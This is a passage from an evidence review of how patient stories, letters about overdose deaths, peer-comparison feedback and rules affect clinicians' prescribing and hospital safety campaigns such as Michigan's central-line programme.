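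| Quarter | Slides on display | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | Patients given the drugs, per 100, if 25 at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2014 | Neither | 1 | 25 |
| October to December 2014 | Both | 0.85 (0.78 to 0.92) | 22 |
| January to March 2015 | Text only | 0.89 (0.82 to 0.97) | 23 |
| April to June 2015 | Picture story only | 0.87 (0.80 to 0.95) | 22 |
| July to September 2015 | Neither | 0.81 (0.75 to 0.89) | 21 |

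The first two rows are weak evidence that the slides worked, because prescribing seems to have been falling before either slide appeared, and it was lowest in the final quarter, after both had gone. The picture story and the text slide did about equally well in the quarters when each ran alone, despite the large gap in what residents remembered.

Every ward computer showed the same slides at the same time, so there was no comparable group of doctors who went without them, and we can't know how far prescribing would have fallen anyway. Comparing the quarters doesn't cleanly separate the effects of the two slides either, because doctors who saw the picture story in the autumn may still have remembered it in the winter, when only the text was showing.

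Surgical wards had the same screensavers, but their prescribing did not fall significantly. Perhaps the screensavers did nothing and some other effort was changing habits on the medical wards. Or perhaps surgeons spend less time at the computers, as Sinnenberg and colleagues suggest. Of the 38 residents who said they were prescribing fewer of these drugs than a year earlier, only three attributed the change to the screensavers.

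### Trials since 2020

No randomised trial published between 2020 and 2026 appears to have compared how clinicians treat patients after hearing or reading a story with how they treat them after receiving a guideline. Researchers have measured prescribing after letters about a patient's death, and hospital-wide programmes have used stories alongside many other interventions, but neither shows the effect of a teaching story on its own.

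Weill Cornell Medicine, a medical school in New York, once planned almost exactly the trial needed to answer this question. *What influences physicians' decisions* would have given doctors guidelines, price information or one patient's story, and compared how many non-recommended tests, procedures and drugs they ordered. The registry lists the trial as withdrawn, meaning it stopped before enrolling anyone.

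Recent randomised trials of stories have mostly focused on attitudes. I.M. Matters' *Stories to change clinicians' views of substance use* (2022) describes a trial of written vignettes and visual campaigns meant to reduce stigma towards patients with addictions. Hooker, Crain and colleagues' *A randomized controlled trial of an intervention to reduce stigma* (2023) had a similar aim with primary care clinicians.

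A story does not need a large effect to do better than a guideline alone. *Printed educational materials directed at Ontario family physicians do not improve adherence* (2021) reports a trial in which researchers mailed family doctors printed advice on managing diabetes, and their care did not improve. The trial could not show whether the doctors disagreed with the advice, forgot it or never opened the envelope. If unopened envelopes were the problem, a story could help as the newsletter vignettes did, by getting more people to look.

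The missing trial, comparing a story with a guideline, looks feasible. *Prescription Drug Monitoring Program Reminder Emails, Program Use, and Prescribing* reports a trial that ran from January 2024 to November 2025 and randomised Minnesota clinicians who rarely or never checked the state's monitoring database. Two groups were sent up to two emails each, which pointed out that they were not using the database and linked to its website. One group's version focused on the state's legal requirements. A third group received usual care. The researchers then measured database use and prescribing. The same design could have included a fourth group that received the story of Frank.

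## What changes prescribing more: a patient's death, a comparison with colleagues, or a rule?

Each of these can lower prescribing a little, but no trial appears to have tested all three against one another. Researchers can still make a rough comparison for opioid painkillers, because they can see what doctors prescribe without having to ask. In California, for example, pharmacies must report weekly to a state database on the controlled drugs they dispense.

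### A letter from the medical examiner

Doctors often don't learn that a patient has died of an overdose. The patient stops coming, while others return for refills looking well, so opioids seem safer to the doctor than they are. *Informing Clinicians of a Patient’s Fatal Overdose Changes Their Prescribing Behavior*, a press release from the University of Southern California's Schaeffer Center, describes a trial that informed clinicians of such deaths. Jason Doctor, a public policy researcher at the university, led the trial and published the results in 2018.

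His team identified 170 people in San Diego County who had died of an overdose in the year to June 2016, and the 861 clinicians who had prescribed opioids or other risky drugs to them. The researchers randomly divided the dead into two groups. The medical examiner's office sent letters to the 404 clinicians who had prescribed to one group but not to the 457 who had prescribed to the other.

*Doctors nudged by overdose letter prescribe fewer opioids* (Johnson, 2018) quotes the letter's opening words, "This is a courtesy communication to inform you that your patient". The letter then gave the patient's name, date of birth and date of death, followed by some guidance on safer prescribing. It is narrative evidence, but it has so little plot that it would probably fail the test that Freeman and colleagues set for a story. A doctor who remembered the patient could fill in some of what the letter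 left out.

From one to four months after the letters went out, opioid prescribing fell 9.7% more among recipients than among other clinicians. According to Psychiatric News' *Opioid Prescribing Found to Drop After Physicians Notified of Patient Death* (2018), recipients went from prescribing 72.5 to 65.7 morphine milligram equivalents (the matching dose of morphine) a day each, while the others stayed at about 71.6. The drop is a little less than one 5 mg oxycodone tablet per clinician per day. Recipients were also about 7% less likely to start new patients on opioids.

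David Clark, a pain specialist at Stanford who did not work on the trial, told Johnson he was surprised that the effect wasn't larger. He thought doctors might easily have blamed another prescriber. That was often possible, because the people who died had filled prescriptions from five or six prescribers on average in their last year. Roneet Lev, an emergency doctor and one of the researchers, found her own name in the data because she had given 15 pills to a patient with a broken eye socket. She hadn't known that another doctor had supplied 300 the day before, but she still felt she could have done better by looking at the patient's records.

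Stefan Kertesz, an addiction researcher, objected that the team had not checked whether patients were better or worse off. Doctors can overreact to a single bad outcome, and patients whose doctors cut off their opioids without support may become suicidal. The trial therefore shows a change in behaviour, the fifth rung of the ladder, but not a reduction in harm.

### A year later

In *Effect of Prescriber Notifications of Patient's Fatal Overdose on Opioid Prescribing*, Doctor, Stewart and colleagues (2023) followed 809 of the clinicians for longer. Between the fourth and twelfth months, the amount of opioids dispensed fell 7.1% more in the letter group than in the other group. The confidence interval ran from 0.4% to 13.8%, so the lasting effect could be very small. Letter recipients still started fewer new patients on opioids than the others did, but they no longer wrote fewer high-dose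 prescriptions.

| Average MME per clinician per week | Letter | No letter |
|---|---|---|
| Before the letters | 328 | 329 |
| Months 1 to 3 | 264 | 289 |
| Months 4 to 12 | 132 | 142 |

Prescribing fell 60% among clinicians who got a letter from the medical examiner and 57% among those who did not. Tracking only the first group would therefore overstate the letter's effect, which is the difference between the two falls. That difference was about 25 MME a week at first and 9 MME a week later. The effect shrank less in percentage terms, because by then both groups were prescribing much less.

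The size of the fall in both groups is doubtful. In the 2018 results, prescribing by clinicians who got no letter held steady over the first three months, but here it fell by 12%. The later figures are estimates from a statistical model that leaves out extreme values, which may explain the difference. A 57% fall within a year is also far steeper than the national trend. Kraemer, Althouse and colleagues (2022) report in *Effect of Different Interventions to Help Primary Care Clinicians* that opioid prescriptions in the United States fell by 40% over the nine years after their 2011 peak. The gap between the groups is more reliable than either fall, since whatever distorted one group's figures probably distorted the other's.

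### Adding a plan to the letter

The Los Angeles County Board of Supervisors had made the letter compulsory, so researchers could not withhold it from anyone. Instead, Doctor, Kelley and colleagues (2024) tested whether they could improve it. In *A randomized trial looking at planning prompts to reduce opioid prescribing*, they randomised 541 clinicians to receive either the standard letter or one that also contained an if/when-then plan.

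Such a plan ties an action to a situation. The new letter advised clinicians to keep its recommendations close when their next patient came in with pain. An engineer who has read about a deleted database might decide, "When I next set up an agent, I will check what it can delete." That is easier to act on than a resolution to be careful, because the situation is the reminder. On the ladder, the plan is meant to help people get from intention to behaviour.

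Clinicians in both groups were initially prescribing about 158 MME a week. Over the following year, this dropped to 103 with the standard letter and to 77 with the plan. The researchers estimated that the plan cut prescribing by a further 12.85% (confidence interval 6.8% to 18.5%). Prescribing of benzodiazepines, sedatives that are especially dangerous when taken with opioids, fell by a further 8.3%.

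The plan probably helped, but the size of its effect is uncertain. The averages of 103 and 77 differ by 25%, about twice the estimate from the team's statistical model. The team also designed the trial to detect a 50% cut, and a small trial that detects a much smaller effect than it was designed for often overestimates that effect.

The plan made the most difference to clinicians who had more than one patient die and so received more than one letter. Doctor and colleagues suggest that these clinicians had more difficult patients, or lacked skills that a clear set of steps could supply. But this group had only 41 clinicians, and the team decided on the analysis after the trial.

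### Which part of the letter worked?

The San Diego letter could have worked because of the case it described, the sense of being watched, the authority of the medical examiner or the advice enclosed. The clinicians who were sent the letter got all four and the comparison group got none, so we can't tell from the comparison which of them changed prescribing.

Jason Doctor has emphasised the effect of a death in a clinician's own practice. He told KFF Health News' *Clinicians Who Learn Of A Patient's Opioid Death Modestly Cut Back* that the crisis "always feels like it is happening elsewhere" to clinicians who know of no such deaths. But Psychiatric News quotes his team as also writing that clinicians may take greater care "when they perceive they are being watched". A doctor who learns that the medical examiner has looked up her prescriptions may well expect further checks.

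Being watched was probably not enough by itself to change how doctors prescribed. *Learning about fatal opioid overdoses changes prescribing behavior* (2018), a summary by the US National Institutes of Health, which funded the trial, mentions earlier studies in which letters pointed out doctors' heavy prescribing but did not change it. Those letters also showed doctors that someone was tracking their prescriptions, but they did not mention a death.

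Warning prescribers about a named patient does not always change what they prescribe, either. In *Effect of Pharmacist Email Alerts on Concurrent Prescribing of Opioids and Benzodiazepines*, Sacarny, Safran and colleagues (2022) tested emails warning practitioners that a particular patient was at risk of a life-threatening interaction between the two drugs. The emails listed the patient's recent prescriptions and steps for making them safer. According to Wagner, Kirkegaard and colleagues (2024), who discuss the trial alongside their own in *Peer Comparison or Guideline-Based Feedback and Postsurgery Opioid Prescriptions*, the alerts did not reduce concurrent prescribing of the two drugs.

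The tasks were different, so these results don't show that only a death changes prescribing. The pharmacists wanted practitioners to change the treatment of one patient who was already taking both drugs, which could mean difficult conversations and coordinating with colleagues. A San Diego doctor could respond by giving the next patient with a sprained ankle fewer pills.

The mailed guidance on diabetes in Ontario did not improve care, so advice may do little on its own. The Los Angeles trial shows that the wording of advice matters when it comes with news of a death. The trial does not measure the effect of the news itself, because both groups received it.

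To separate these explanations, researchers could send otherwise identical letters that do or don't mention the death, and vary whether the medical examiner or a colleague signs them. AESOPS-2, a newer trial led by Jason Doctor, uses a simpler design, comparing notices of fatal and non-fatal overdoses with no notice. Its registry entry, which Syfrah (2021) reproduces, lists 61 participants, probably too few to detect an effect as large as the one in San Diego. The trial finished in March 2024 and the registry posted results in October 2025, but no journal article appears to have followed.

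### Comparisons with colleagues

Audit and feedback means measuring what professionals do, comparing it with a standard and telling them the result. When the standard is what their colleagues do, researchers call it peer comparison. It relies on statistics, but they describe the recipient's own work, unlike the industry averages that most persuasion experiments use.

Daniella Meeker and colleagues tested ways to reduce unnecessary antibiotic prescribing in 47 primary care practices, in a 2016 trial that AHRQ PSNet's *Effect of behavioral interventions on inappropriate antibiotic prescribing among primary care practices* (2017) summarises. Some doctors received emails comparing their rate of unnecessary prescriptions with that of the best performers. MDedge's *Behavioral interventions cut inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* reports that their rate fell from 19.9% to 3.7%. The control group's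 rate also fell, from 24.1% to 13.1%, so the emails account for about five of the 16 percentage points.

CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* reports that unnecessary prescribing rose again in the year after the trial ended, but doctors who had received the comparisons still did significantly better than the controls. The trial's other two methods had no lasting advantage.

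Wagner and colleagues tested peer comparison on opioid prescribing after surgery, with 640 surgeons at 19 hospitals in northern California. Surgeons in two of the three groups got an email if at least two of their patients in the previous month had gone home with more opioids than the guideline for the operation allowed. One group's email compared the surgeon with colleagues, and the other's compared the surgeon with the guideline. A senior figure such as the department chair signed both. The third group got no emails.

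Over the year, 36.8% of patients in the third group went home with more than the guideline amount. Adjusted for the surgeons' earlier habits, the share was 5.8 percentage points lower with peer comparison and 4.7 points lower with guideline feedback. The difference between the two could easily be due to chance. The effects grew over time, and the surgeons who had overprescribed most changed most. Wagner and colleagues found no rise in emergency visits, hospital admissions or repeat opioid prescriptions, though they did not measure patients' pain.

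The researchers could not tell whether surgeons responded to the standard or to learning that somebody was monitoring them. Emails comparing surgeons with colleagues and emails comparing them with a guideline worked about equally well, so the choice of standard seems to matter less than hearing about one's own prescribing. The researchers recommend the guideline version because it is easier to run and because some administrators disliked comparing surgeons with each other.

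Kraemer and colleagues randomised 48 primary care practices and studied 22,616 patients with new pain who had not recently taken opioids. At practices assigned to peer comparison, 2.6% of patients received an opioid, against 4.2% at practices where doctors got only an on-screen guideline alert. In an adjusted analysis combining all the practices assigned to comparison emails, the odds of a prescription were 40% lower.

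But the gap was just as wide before the comparison emails went out. Kraemer and colleagues suggest that doctors knew the emails were coming and adjusted early. Alternatively, those practices may have prescribed less to begin with. The team had meant to check prescribing in the year before the trial but could not get accurate data, so the result is weak evidence that the emails reduced prescribing.

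Cochrane's *Audit and feedback* (2026) reviews a much larger set of 292 randomised studies, most of them with doctors. In the 177 that compared feedback with none and counted how often professionals did the right thing, the median gain was 2.7 percentage points, and the middle half of results ran from 0.0 to 8.6. The average, which gives larger studies more weight, was 6.2 points. The previous version, *Audit and feedback* by Ivers, Yogasingam and colleagues (2025), reported the same figures. Both versions cover studies only up to June 2020, before the trials by Wagner and Kraemer.

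Gains were larger when feedback covered the individual rather than the team, compared people with top performers rather than the average, and involved a colleague they already knew. Gains were also larger with action plans, which fits the Los Angeles result. These patterns come mostly from comparisons between trials that also differed in other ways, so they are less certain than the overall effect.

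### Rules

A rule can require doctors to do something while leaving the decision to them. In Meeker's antibiotic trial, another group of doctors had to type a reason into the patient's record whenever they prescribed an unnecessary antibiotic. Their rate of unnecessary prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2%, about seven points more than the control group's. This was the most effective method during the trial, but a year after the requirement ended its advantage had disappeared, as had that of one other method. Kraemer and colleagues tried the same requirement for opioids. The odds of a prescription were 26% lower, but the difference could have been due to chance.

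Showing doctors a rule without requiring anything of them did little. In Kraemer's trial, every doctor who entered an opioid prescription for one of these patients saw an alert with a short checklist, which included advice to consider other treatments. Doctors went ahead with 394 of the 447 prescriptions (88%). Kraemer and colleagues suspect that most had decided before they saw the alert. Some doctors may also have stopped entering such prescriptions because they expected the alert, and those cases would not be counted in the 88%.

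*Opioid and Naloxone Prescribing Following Insertion of Prompts* examines a response to a legal rule. Kaiser Permanente Southern California, a large healthcare provider, added prompts to its record system to help doctors comply with a state law on opioids and naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses. Doctors then ordered more naloxone and started or renewed fewer opioid prescriptions, but the median amount of opioids per prescriber did not improve. The study had no control group, so prescribing may have been falling anyway.

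Other rules direct doctors to check a patient's record in the state database before prescribing. Columbia Public Health's *New Randomized Trial Shows Simple Letters Promote Better-Informed Opioid Prescribing* describes letters that encouraged these checks among clinicians who prescribed opioids together with other risky drugs. The clinicians checked significantly more often, and the increase lasted. But Wagner and colleagues report that the letters did not reduce the prescribing of opioids with benzodiazepines, a combination the checks were meant to discourage.

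Legal limits on dose or duration are harder to assess because a law normally applies to everyone in a state at once. The USC press release claims that mandated limits have not been shown to have much impact, but it gives no figures, and the university was promoting its own alternative. Kraemer and colleagues offer some evidence the other way. Based on earlier data from one of their three health systems, they had expected 15% to 20% of patients to receive an opioid, but 3.1% did. They credit state, federal and insurers' initiatives with much of the decline. If they are right, rules and official pressure changed prescribing more than any letter or email in these trials, though it is unclear which rules were responsible.

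### The effects side by side

| What clinicians received | Compared with | Source | Measure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter about a patient's death, months 1 to 3 | No letter | Doctor and colleagues, San Diego | Amount of opioids | 9.7% lower |
| The same letter, months 4 to 12 | No letter | Doctor and colleagues, San Diego | Amount of opioids | 7.1% lower |
| Letter about a death, with a plan | The letter without a plan | Doctor and colleagues, Los Angeles | Amount of opioids | 12.85% lower |
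| Comparison with colleagues | No email | Wagner and colleagues | Patients given more opioids than the guideline allows | 5.8 points lower |
| Comparison with a guideline | No email | Wagner and colleagues | Patients given more opioids than the guideline allows | 4.7 points lower |
| Comparison with colleagues | Guideline alert | Kraemer and colleagues | Odds of an opioid prescription | 40% lower, also before the emails |
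| Having to give a reason | Guideline alert | Kraemer and colleagues | Odds of an opioid prescription | 26% lower, could be chance |
| Comparison with top performers | Control group | MDedge | Unnecessary antibiotics | About 5 points lower |
| Having to give a reason | Control group | MDedge | Unnecessary antibiotics | About 7 points lower |
| Audit and feedback of any kind | No feedback | Cochrane | Cases handled as recommended | 2.7 points higher (median) |

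The figures in the last column can't be used to rank the methods because they measure different things. One is a 9.7% fall in the amount of opioids. Another is a 5.8-point fall in the share of patients who get too much, which a surgeon can achieve by reducing a few large prescriptions. The 12.85% in Los Angeles is in addition to any effect of the standard letter.

Wagner and colleagues also recorded the total amount of opioids per patient, which can be compared with the San Diego result. The total was 4.6 MME, or about 7%, lower with peer comparison than in the group without emails. That is close to the San Diego effect, but the confidence interval ran from 18.8 MME lower to 9.6 MME higher, so the emails may have made no difference to the total.

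The trials also differed in which clinicians they contacted. Everyone in the letter trials had prescribed to somebody who later died of an overdose, whereas Wagner's emails went to surgeons who had exceeded a guideline, whether or not any patient had come to harm. A hospital can send such feedback as soon as prescriptions look too large, but a medical examiner can write only after a death.

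## What part did stories play in hospital safety campaigns?

Hospital campaigns have usually told stories alongside checklists, infection figures and training, so nobody has measured how much the stories added. In the best-documented campaign, in Michigan, infections fell by about two thirds. Its leaders came to believe that the story of one child's death helped convince staff that infections they had accepted as normal were preventable.

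### The Michigan programme

A central line is a narrow tube that staff insert into a large vein, with its tip near the heart, to give drugs and fluids. Bacteria can travel along it into the blood and cause an infection. In *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006) put deaths from these infections in American intensive care units at up to 28,000 a year.

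Peter Pronovost, a doctor at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore, ran the programme with Michigan's hospital association. It asked staff to wash their hands, clean the patient's skin with the disinfectant chlorhexidine, use full sterile coverings, avoid placing lines in the groin, and remove lines that patients no longer needed. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention already recommended all five steps, so the task was to get staff to follow them every time.

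Each unit wrote its own checklist for inserting the line. A nurse watched the doctor and, except in an emergency, could stop the procedure if the doctor skipped a step. Units kept all the supplies on one cart. The organisers wrote to hospital chief executives asking them to stock chlorhexidine, and within six weeks 43 of the 67 hospitals had it on their carts. Team leaders received training through regular conference calls and statewide workshops, and each unit got regular reports of its own infection figures.

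Units measured infections per 1,000 catheter-days, with one catheter-day meaning one patient with a catheter for one day. The average rate fell from 7.7 before the programme to 1.4 at 16 to 18 months after a unit adopted it. For a unit with 150 catheter-days a month, that is a drop from slightly more than one infection a month to about one every five months. The median rate fell from 2.7 to zero within three months.

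The study had no control group, because every unit wanted to take part and choose its own starting date. Only 55 of the 103 units had figures from before they started, although the 53 with complete data showed a similar fall. The researchers did not check how often staff followed the five steps or test the parts of the programme separately.

Later research suggests that the programme did have an effect. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison in which deaths in hospital fell at 95 participating hospitals relative to 364 others in the region, although deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly. It also cites a randomised trial outside Michigan, in which infections fell faster at hospitals using the programme than the general trend would explain.

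### Josie King

At the Michigan workshops, staff heard about Josie King, who died at Johns Hopkins hospital in 2001, at 18 months old. In her 2002 speech *What Happened to Josie?*, her mother, Sorrel King, describes how Josie climbed into a hot bath and was burned. She recovered well, and the family was preparing to welcome her home. Then she began to scream for drinks, which the staff had told her mother not to give her. Her eyes rolled back, but two nurses said she was fine.

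The next morning her mother demanded a doctor. The team gave Josie a drug that reverses the effects of opioids, let her drink nearly a litre of juice, and ordered that she get no more opioids. At one o'clock a nurse arrived with a syringe of methadone, an opioid. King objected, but the nurse said the orders had changed and gave Josie the drug. Josie's heart stopped, and she died two days later.

King attributes the death to severe dehydration and misused narcotics, and mentions the central line only to say that staff had taken it out. But *Explaining Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues, 2011) describes the version told at the workshops as a series of hospital errors that began with a catheter infection. The accounts may both be accurate, since an infection could have come before the events King describes, but people would learn different lessons from them. Someone who heard only King's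 speech would probably conclude that nurses should listen to parents and check changed orders, and a checklist for inserting lines doesn't address either of these.

A story about harm that had several causes can support different campaigns, depending on where the teller begins. In the trial where patients taught junior doctors, the doctors who heard patients' accounts gave most weight to communication. In Michigan, the organisers started the story at the infection and then offered a checklist to prevent it.

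### What each part may have done

*Explaining Michigan* sets out a theory of why the programme worked. Three social scientists and two of the programme's leaders, Pronovost and Christine Goeschel, developed the theory from the original plans and the leaders' recollections.

| Part of the programme | Suggested effect |
|---|---|
| Josie King's story | Made infections look like avoidable harm to a particular child |
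| Infection figures | Showed that some units did better, and later whether a unit's own efforts were working |
| Checklist, with a nurse watching | Exposed skipped steps and gave nurses grounds to interrupt doctors |
| Supply cart | Saved time, and showed that the hospital was putting resources into the problem |
| Calls and workshops | Created a community whose good opinion the members wanted to keep |
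| Pressure on laggards | Made it awkward to join and then do nothing |

Dixon-Woods and colleagues argue that the story and the figures worked together. Many intensive care staff had regarded infections as a normal result of treating very sick people. The story challenged that belief by showing the harm done to a particular patient, and it put staff in the uncomfortable role of "accidental perpetrators". The programme then offered them a way to make amends. The figures showed that infection rates varied widely between units, which was hard to explain if infections were inevitable.

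On this account, the story and the table each made up for a weakness in the other. Staff could have dismissed the story alone as a rare failure at somebody else's hospital, or seen only the table and decided that their own rate was about normal. Allen and colleagues also found that messages combining both kinds of evidence worked best, though the advantage was very small.

Josie's story probably did little to get units to join the programme. Forty signed up after an invitation in the hospital association's newsletter, and others asked to take part as word spread. Staff heard the story at a workshop after their hospitals had already committed, though it may still have affected how hard they tried.

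Other parts of the campaign relied less on persuasion. If a unit did not send its figures, the leaders contacted the hospital's chief executive, and if the figures still did not come, they asked the unit to withdraw. No unit withdrew. The leaders also invited nurses to call them if a doctor skipped a step and insisted on continuing. No nurse called for that reason, but some said that threatening to call was very effective.

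The theory is plausible but largely untested, because nobody observed the units while the programme was running. People who have led a successful campaign may also remember its inspiring moments better than its routine ones. In the later English study, Dixon-Woods and her co-authors acknowledge that the Michigan programme may not have worked as they had suggested.

### England tries to match Michigan

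From April 2009 to March 2011, a government agency ran a programme called Matching Michigan in more than 200 English intensive care units, using much the same clinical steps as the Michigan project. The average infection rate in adult units fell from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 catheter-days, almost exactly Michigan's final figure.

But the English units joined in four groups, one after another, which made it possible to check whether the programme was responsible for the fall in infections. If it was, infections should have stayed high in the units still waiting to start. Instead, each new group began with a rate close to the one the previous group had already reached. Infections patients had caught before intensive care, which the programme did not target, fell at the same pace.

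English hospitals had been under pressure for years to reduce infections. Reporting bloodstream infections with MRSA, a bacterium resistant to many antibiotics, had been mandatory since 2001. The Department of Health had promoted nearly the same steps for central lines since 2007, and some hospitals' income depended partly on following them. Many units already used chlorhexidine. Waiting units could also read the programme's materials on a public website, and Michigan's success was well known, so the comparison may understate the programme's effect.

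Dixon-Woods and colleagues visited 17 of the participating units and two others, spending about 910 hours observing and interviewing 98 staff. In one of the 17, staff said the programme had transformed their care. In five, it had strengthened work already under way, and in the other 11, staff gave it little credit for what they did.

Staff in the transformed unit did not know they had a problem until they saw its high infection rate, which shocked them. A determined consultant then insisted that senior doctors follow the same rules as juniors, and had nurses watch both. Elsewhere, staff sometimes dismissed high rates as bad data, or took low rates as proof that they need not change anything, even when the data were too poor to show this.

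Most units also did not use the checklist as intended. Only eight of the 17 understood that someone should use it while the doctor was inserting the line, and only two consistently did so. One junior doctor, who knew the rule, described inserting lines with "just a pair of gloves" because the consultant did it that way and the doctor was more afraid of the consultant than of breaking the rule.

The English programme also built little of the community that Michigan had. Staff attended two training events, and the conference calls stopped because few people joined them. Many saw the programme as another government order about a problem they had already solved. In one unit, somebody crossed out "Matching Michigan" on a file and wrote "Exceeding Michigan".

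The comparison of the two programmes covers meetings, leadership and data collection but not whether staff heard a patient's story, so it doesn't show whether a story would have helped. It does suggest a limit to what stories can do. In Michigan, the story was meant to convince staff that infections were a problem they could solve. Many English staff already believed that, and a story about a dead child might have seemed to them like an accusation.

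The programme did lead to better measurement. According to *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*, units had detected and reported infections inconsistently, so a new body created a standard national surveillance system.

### The 100,000 Lives Campaign

The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), an American non-profit organisation, hosted the conference where Sorrel King spoke in 2002. At the same annual event two years later, IHI's president, Donald Berwick, launched a campaign to prevent 100,000 deaths in American hospitals by 14 June 2006. According to IHI's *100,000 Lives Campaign*, the slogan was "Some is not a number. Soon is not a time." About 3,100 hospitals joined, roughly three quarters of the national total.

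IHI offered free guidance on six measures, including Michigan's steps against line infections, and King contributed her story. According to TheTVDB, an online television database, a documentary follows her from grieving mother to activist and then shows her joining Berwick to save 100,000 lives. The Josie King Foundation's *The Josie King Story*, a film of her speech, is still sold as a way to inspire hospital staff.

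Even the campaign's figures came in a form that people could picture. The Associated Press began its report on the results by recalling an earlier estimate that medical errors killed a jet plane full of people every day. The goal was also a count of people, and *The 100,000 lives campaign* defined a life saved as a patient who left hospital alive and would have died without the campaign's changes. A hospital can name a child who died after an error, but it can't identify the patients it saved this way and can only estimate how many there were.

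In June 2006 IHI announced that hospitals had prevented an estimated 122,300 deaths. It had compared deaths during the campaign with the number it would have expected from the 2004 figures. Robert Wachter, a specialist in hospital medicine, and Pronovost praised the campaign but disputed the estimate.

Wachter and Pronovost objected most to the adjustment for how ill patients were. Without it, the estimate was about 33,000 lives saved. The other 89,000 or so depended on patients having become much sicker within 18 months, which they found hard to believe. Hospitals had also supplied only 39,196 of a possible 54,000 monthly reports, and IHI had estimated the rest.

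IHI also hadn't accounted for the existing decline in hospital death rates. Wachter and Pronovost compared this to testing a flu drug as the flu season ends and crediting the drug with the drop in cases. England's results a few years later showed how large such a trend can be.

Berwick and two colleagues replied that the data were good enough for their purpose. They said the estimate would still be 114,400 even if hospitals that sent no data had not improved at all. They had deliberately left the existing trend in to count all the improvement during the period, including any the campaign had not caused. They also agreed that their measurements could not show how many deaths the campaign itself had prevented.

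This caveat did not always reach the public. The Associated Press reported that the campaign "has saved an estimated 122,300 lives". Wachter and Pronovost had also heard hospital chief executives cite their own hospitals' lives-saved figures as proof of good work. A precise number can mislead as easily as a vivid story, and people may question it less because it looks like a measurement.

The two sides also argued about one of the six measures, rapid response teams, which hurry to a ward when a patient is getting worse. The only randomised trial had found no benefit. Berwick's side called it inconclusive because it had recorded far fewer emergencies than its designers expected. Wachter and Pronovost thought the campaign was pressing hospitals to adopt an unproven measure, probably to the detriment of others. Josie's story can't show whether these teams save lives, though her last night on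 the ward makes them sound obviously necessary.

### A checklist without the campaign

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has the operating team pause three times to confirm details such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and whether antibiotics have been given. In a 2009 study of eight hospitals around the world, deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after staff began using the checklist, and complications fell from 11% to 7%. Like the Michigan study, this one compared results before and after the change and had no randomly assigned control group.

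From July 2010, Ontario required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist, and they soon reported using one in nearly all operations. Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared more than 200,000 procedures at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted a checklist. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but both changes could easily have been due to chance.

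The result is compatible with a cut of up to a fifth in the odds of death, but not with the near-halving found in the earlier study. One explanation is that staff ticked the boxes without changing how they worked, as some English units did with the central line checklist. The requirement measured reported use, which a hurried team can achieve without a real conversation. Ontario's patients also faced a lower risk to begin with, which left less room for improvement. And the earlier study may have overstated the benefit, since its eight hospitals had volunteered and could have been improving anyway.

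Ontario's rule came without Michigan's workshops, monthly comparisons between units or nurse observers, so the absence of a clear benefit doesn't show that a good story in particular was missing.

### Stories, reporting and blame

A hospital in Bath, England, used stories to encourage staff to report incidents. The Health Foundation's *Changing the culture around patient safety using multimedia communication strategies* describes how the team worked with a journalist to produce short animations of real incidents, a phone app, newsletter items, a display of ward figures, and a sticker that staff placed in a patient's notes after a safety incident.

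Reporting rose in the three areas where the project worked and across the whole hospital. Staff elsewhere may have heard about the project, or reporting may already have been rising. A higher reporting rate does not show whether patients were safer.

Junior doctors found the animations a little childish and suggested that senior clinicians tell the stories instead. That fits a senior nurse's account from England's intensive care units that hearing from another consultant who had adopted the programme had a "huge impact". A senior doctor who describes a mistake also shows juniors that admitting one doesn't have to end a career.

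Staff liked the sticker at first, but it later raised worries about blame. An animation can disguise the people involved, but a sticker in a patient's notes links the incident to a case that colleagues can look up. The sticker may therefore have undermined the animation, which encouraged staff to be open, by making openness riskier.

The way a story is told can also assign blame. *Changing the narratives for patient safety* (Pronovost, Sutcliffe and colleagues, 2017) argues that two common beliefs hold back progress: that harm is inevitable, and that safety depends mainly on how clinicians behave. Michigan's use of Josie's story challenged the first belief, but may have strengthened the second by presenting staff as accidental perpetrators. A listener could easily come away angry with one nurse and indifferent to the system of verbal orders.

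In Wales, the national 1000 Lives campaign wrote guidance on collecting patients' stories. *Using patient stories with boards* (Clarke, 2010) adapted it for the directors who run English hospitals. Directors rarely treat patients, but they control budgets and priorities. Clarke hopes that hearing about harm to their own patients will stop them assuming that such harm happens only elsewhere. Medical examiners' letters about overdose deaths may affect doctors in the same way.

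Much of the guide concerns what can go wrong. Patients may fear that criticism will affect their future care. Directors who question a patient too sharply, or try to justify what happened, may discourage the patient from speaking openly. If no action follows, people will come to see the stories as a waste of time. Sorrel King's talks have also moved towards action. According to the Josie King Foundation's *Raising Awareness*, she now tells Josie's story briefly and spends most of the time on safety programmes.

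One hospital trust told Clarke that a story changed the discussion at board meetings because "it focuses their minds for the day". The guide gives no evidence that the directors' attention lasted or led them to spend money differently.

### Separating the story from the rest

With a fair comparison group, researchers can tell whether a campaign that introduces all its measures at once works, but not how much each measure contributed. Michigan's staff might have done just as well without hearing Josie's story. Or they might have ignored the checklist without it, in which case the story was essential even though it prevented no infections by itself. Comparing Michigan with Ontario does not answer this question, because the two differed in much more than whether staff heard a story.

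A hospital group could test whether stories help by giving every unit the checklist, figures and training, and choosing half at random to hear a patient's story as well. Suppose it had 100 units, each with 150 catheter-days a month and an infection rate of two per 1,000 catheter-days. Over a year, the 50 units without the story would have about 180 infections. If the story cut infections by a fifth, the other 50 would have about 144. A trial of that size would have only about an even chance of detecting the difference, and less if infection rates varied a lot between units.

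The organisers could also count how often doctors skipped a step and how often a nurse stopped them, since skipped steps are probably much more common than infections.

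## When does a vivid incident draw attention to the wrong risk?

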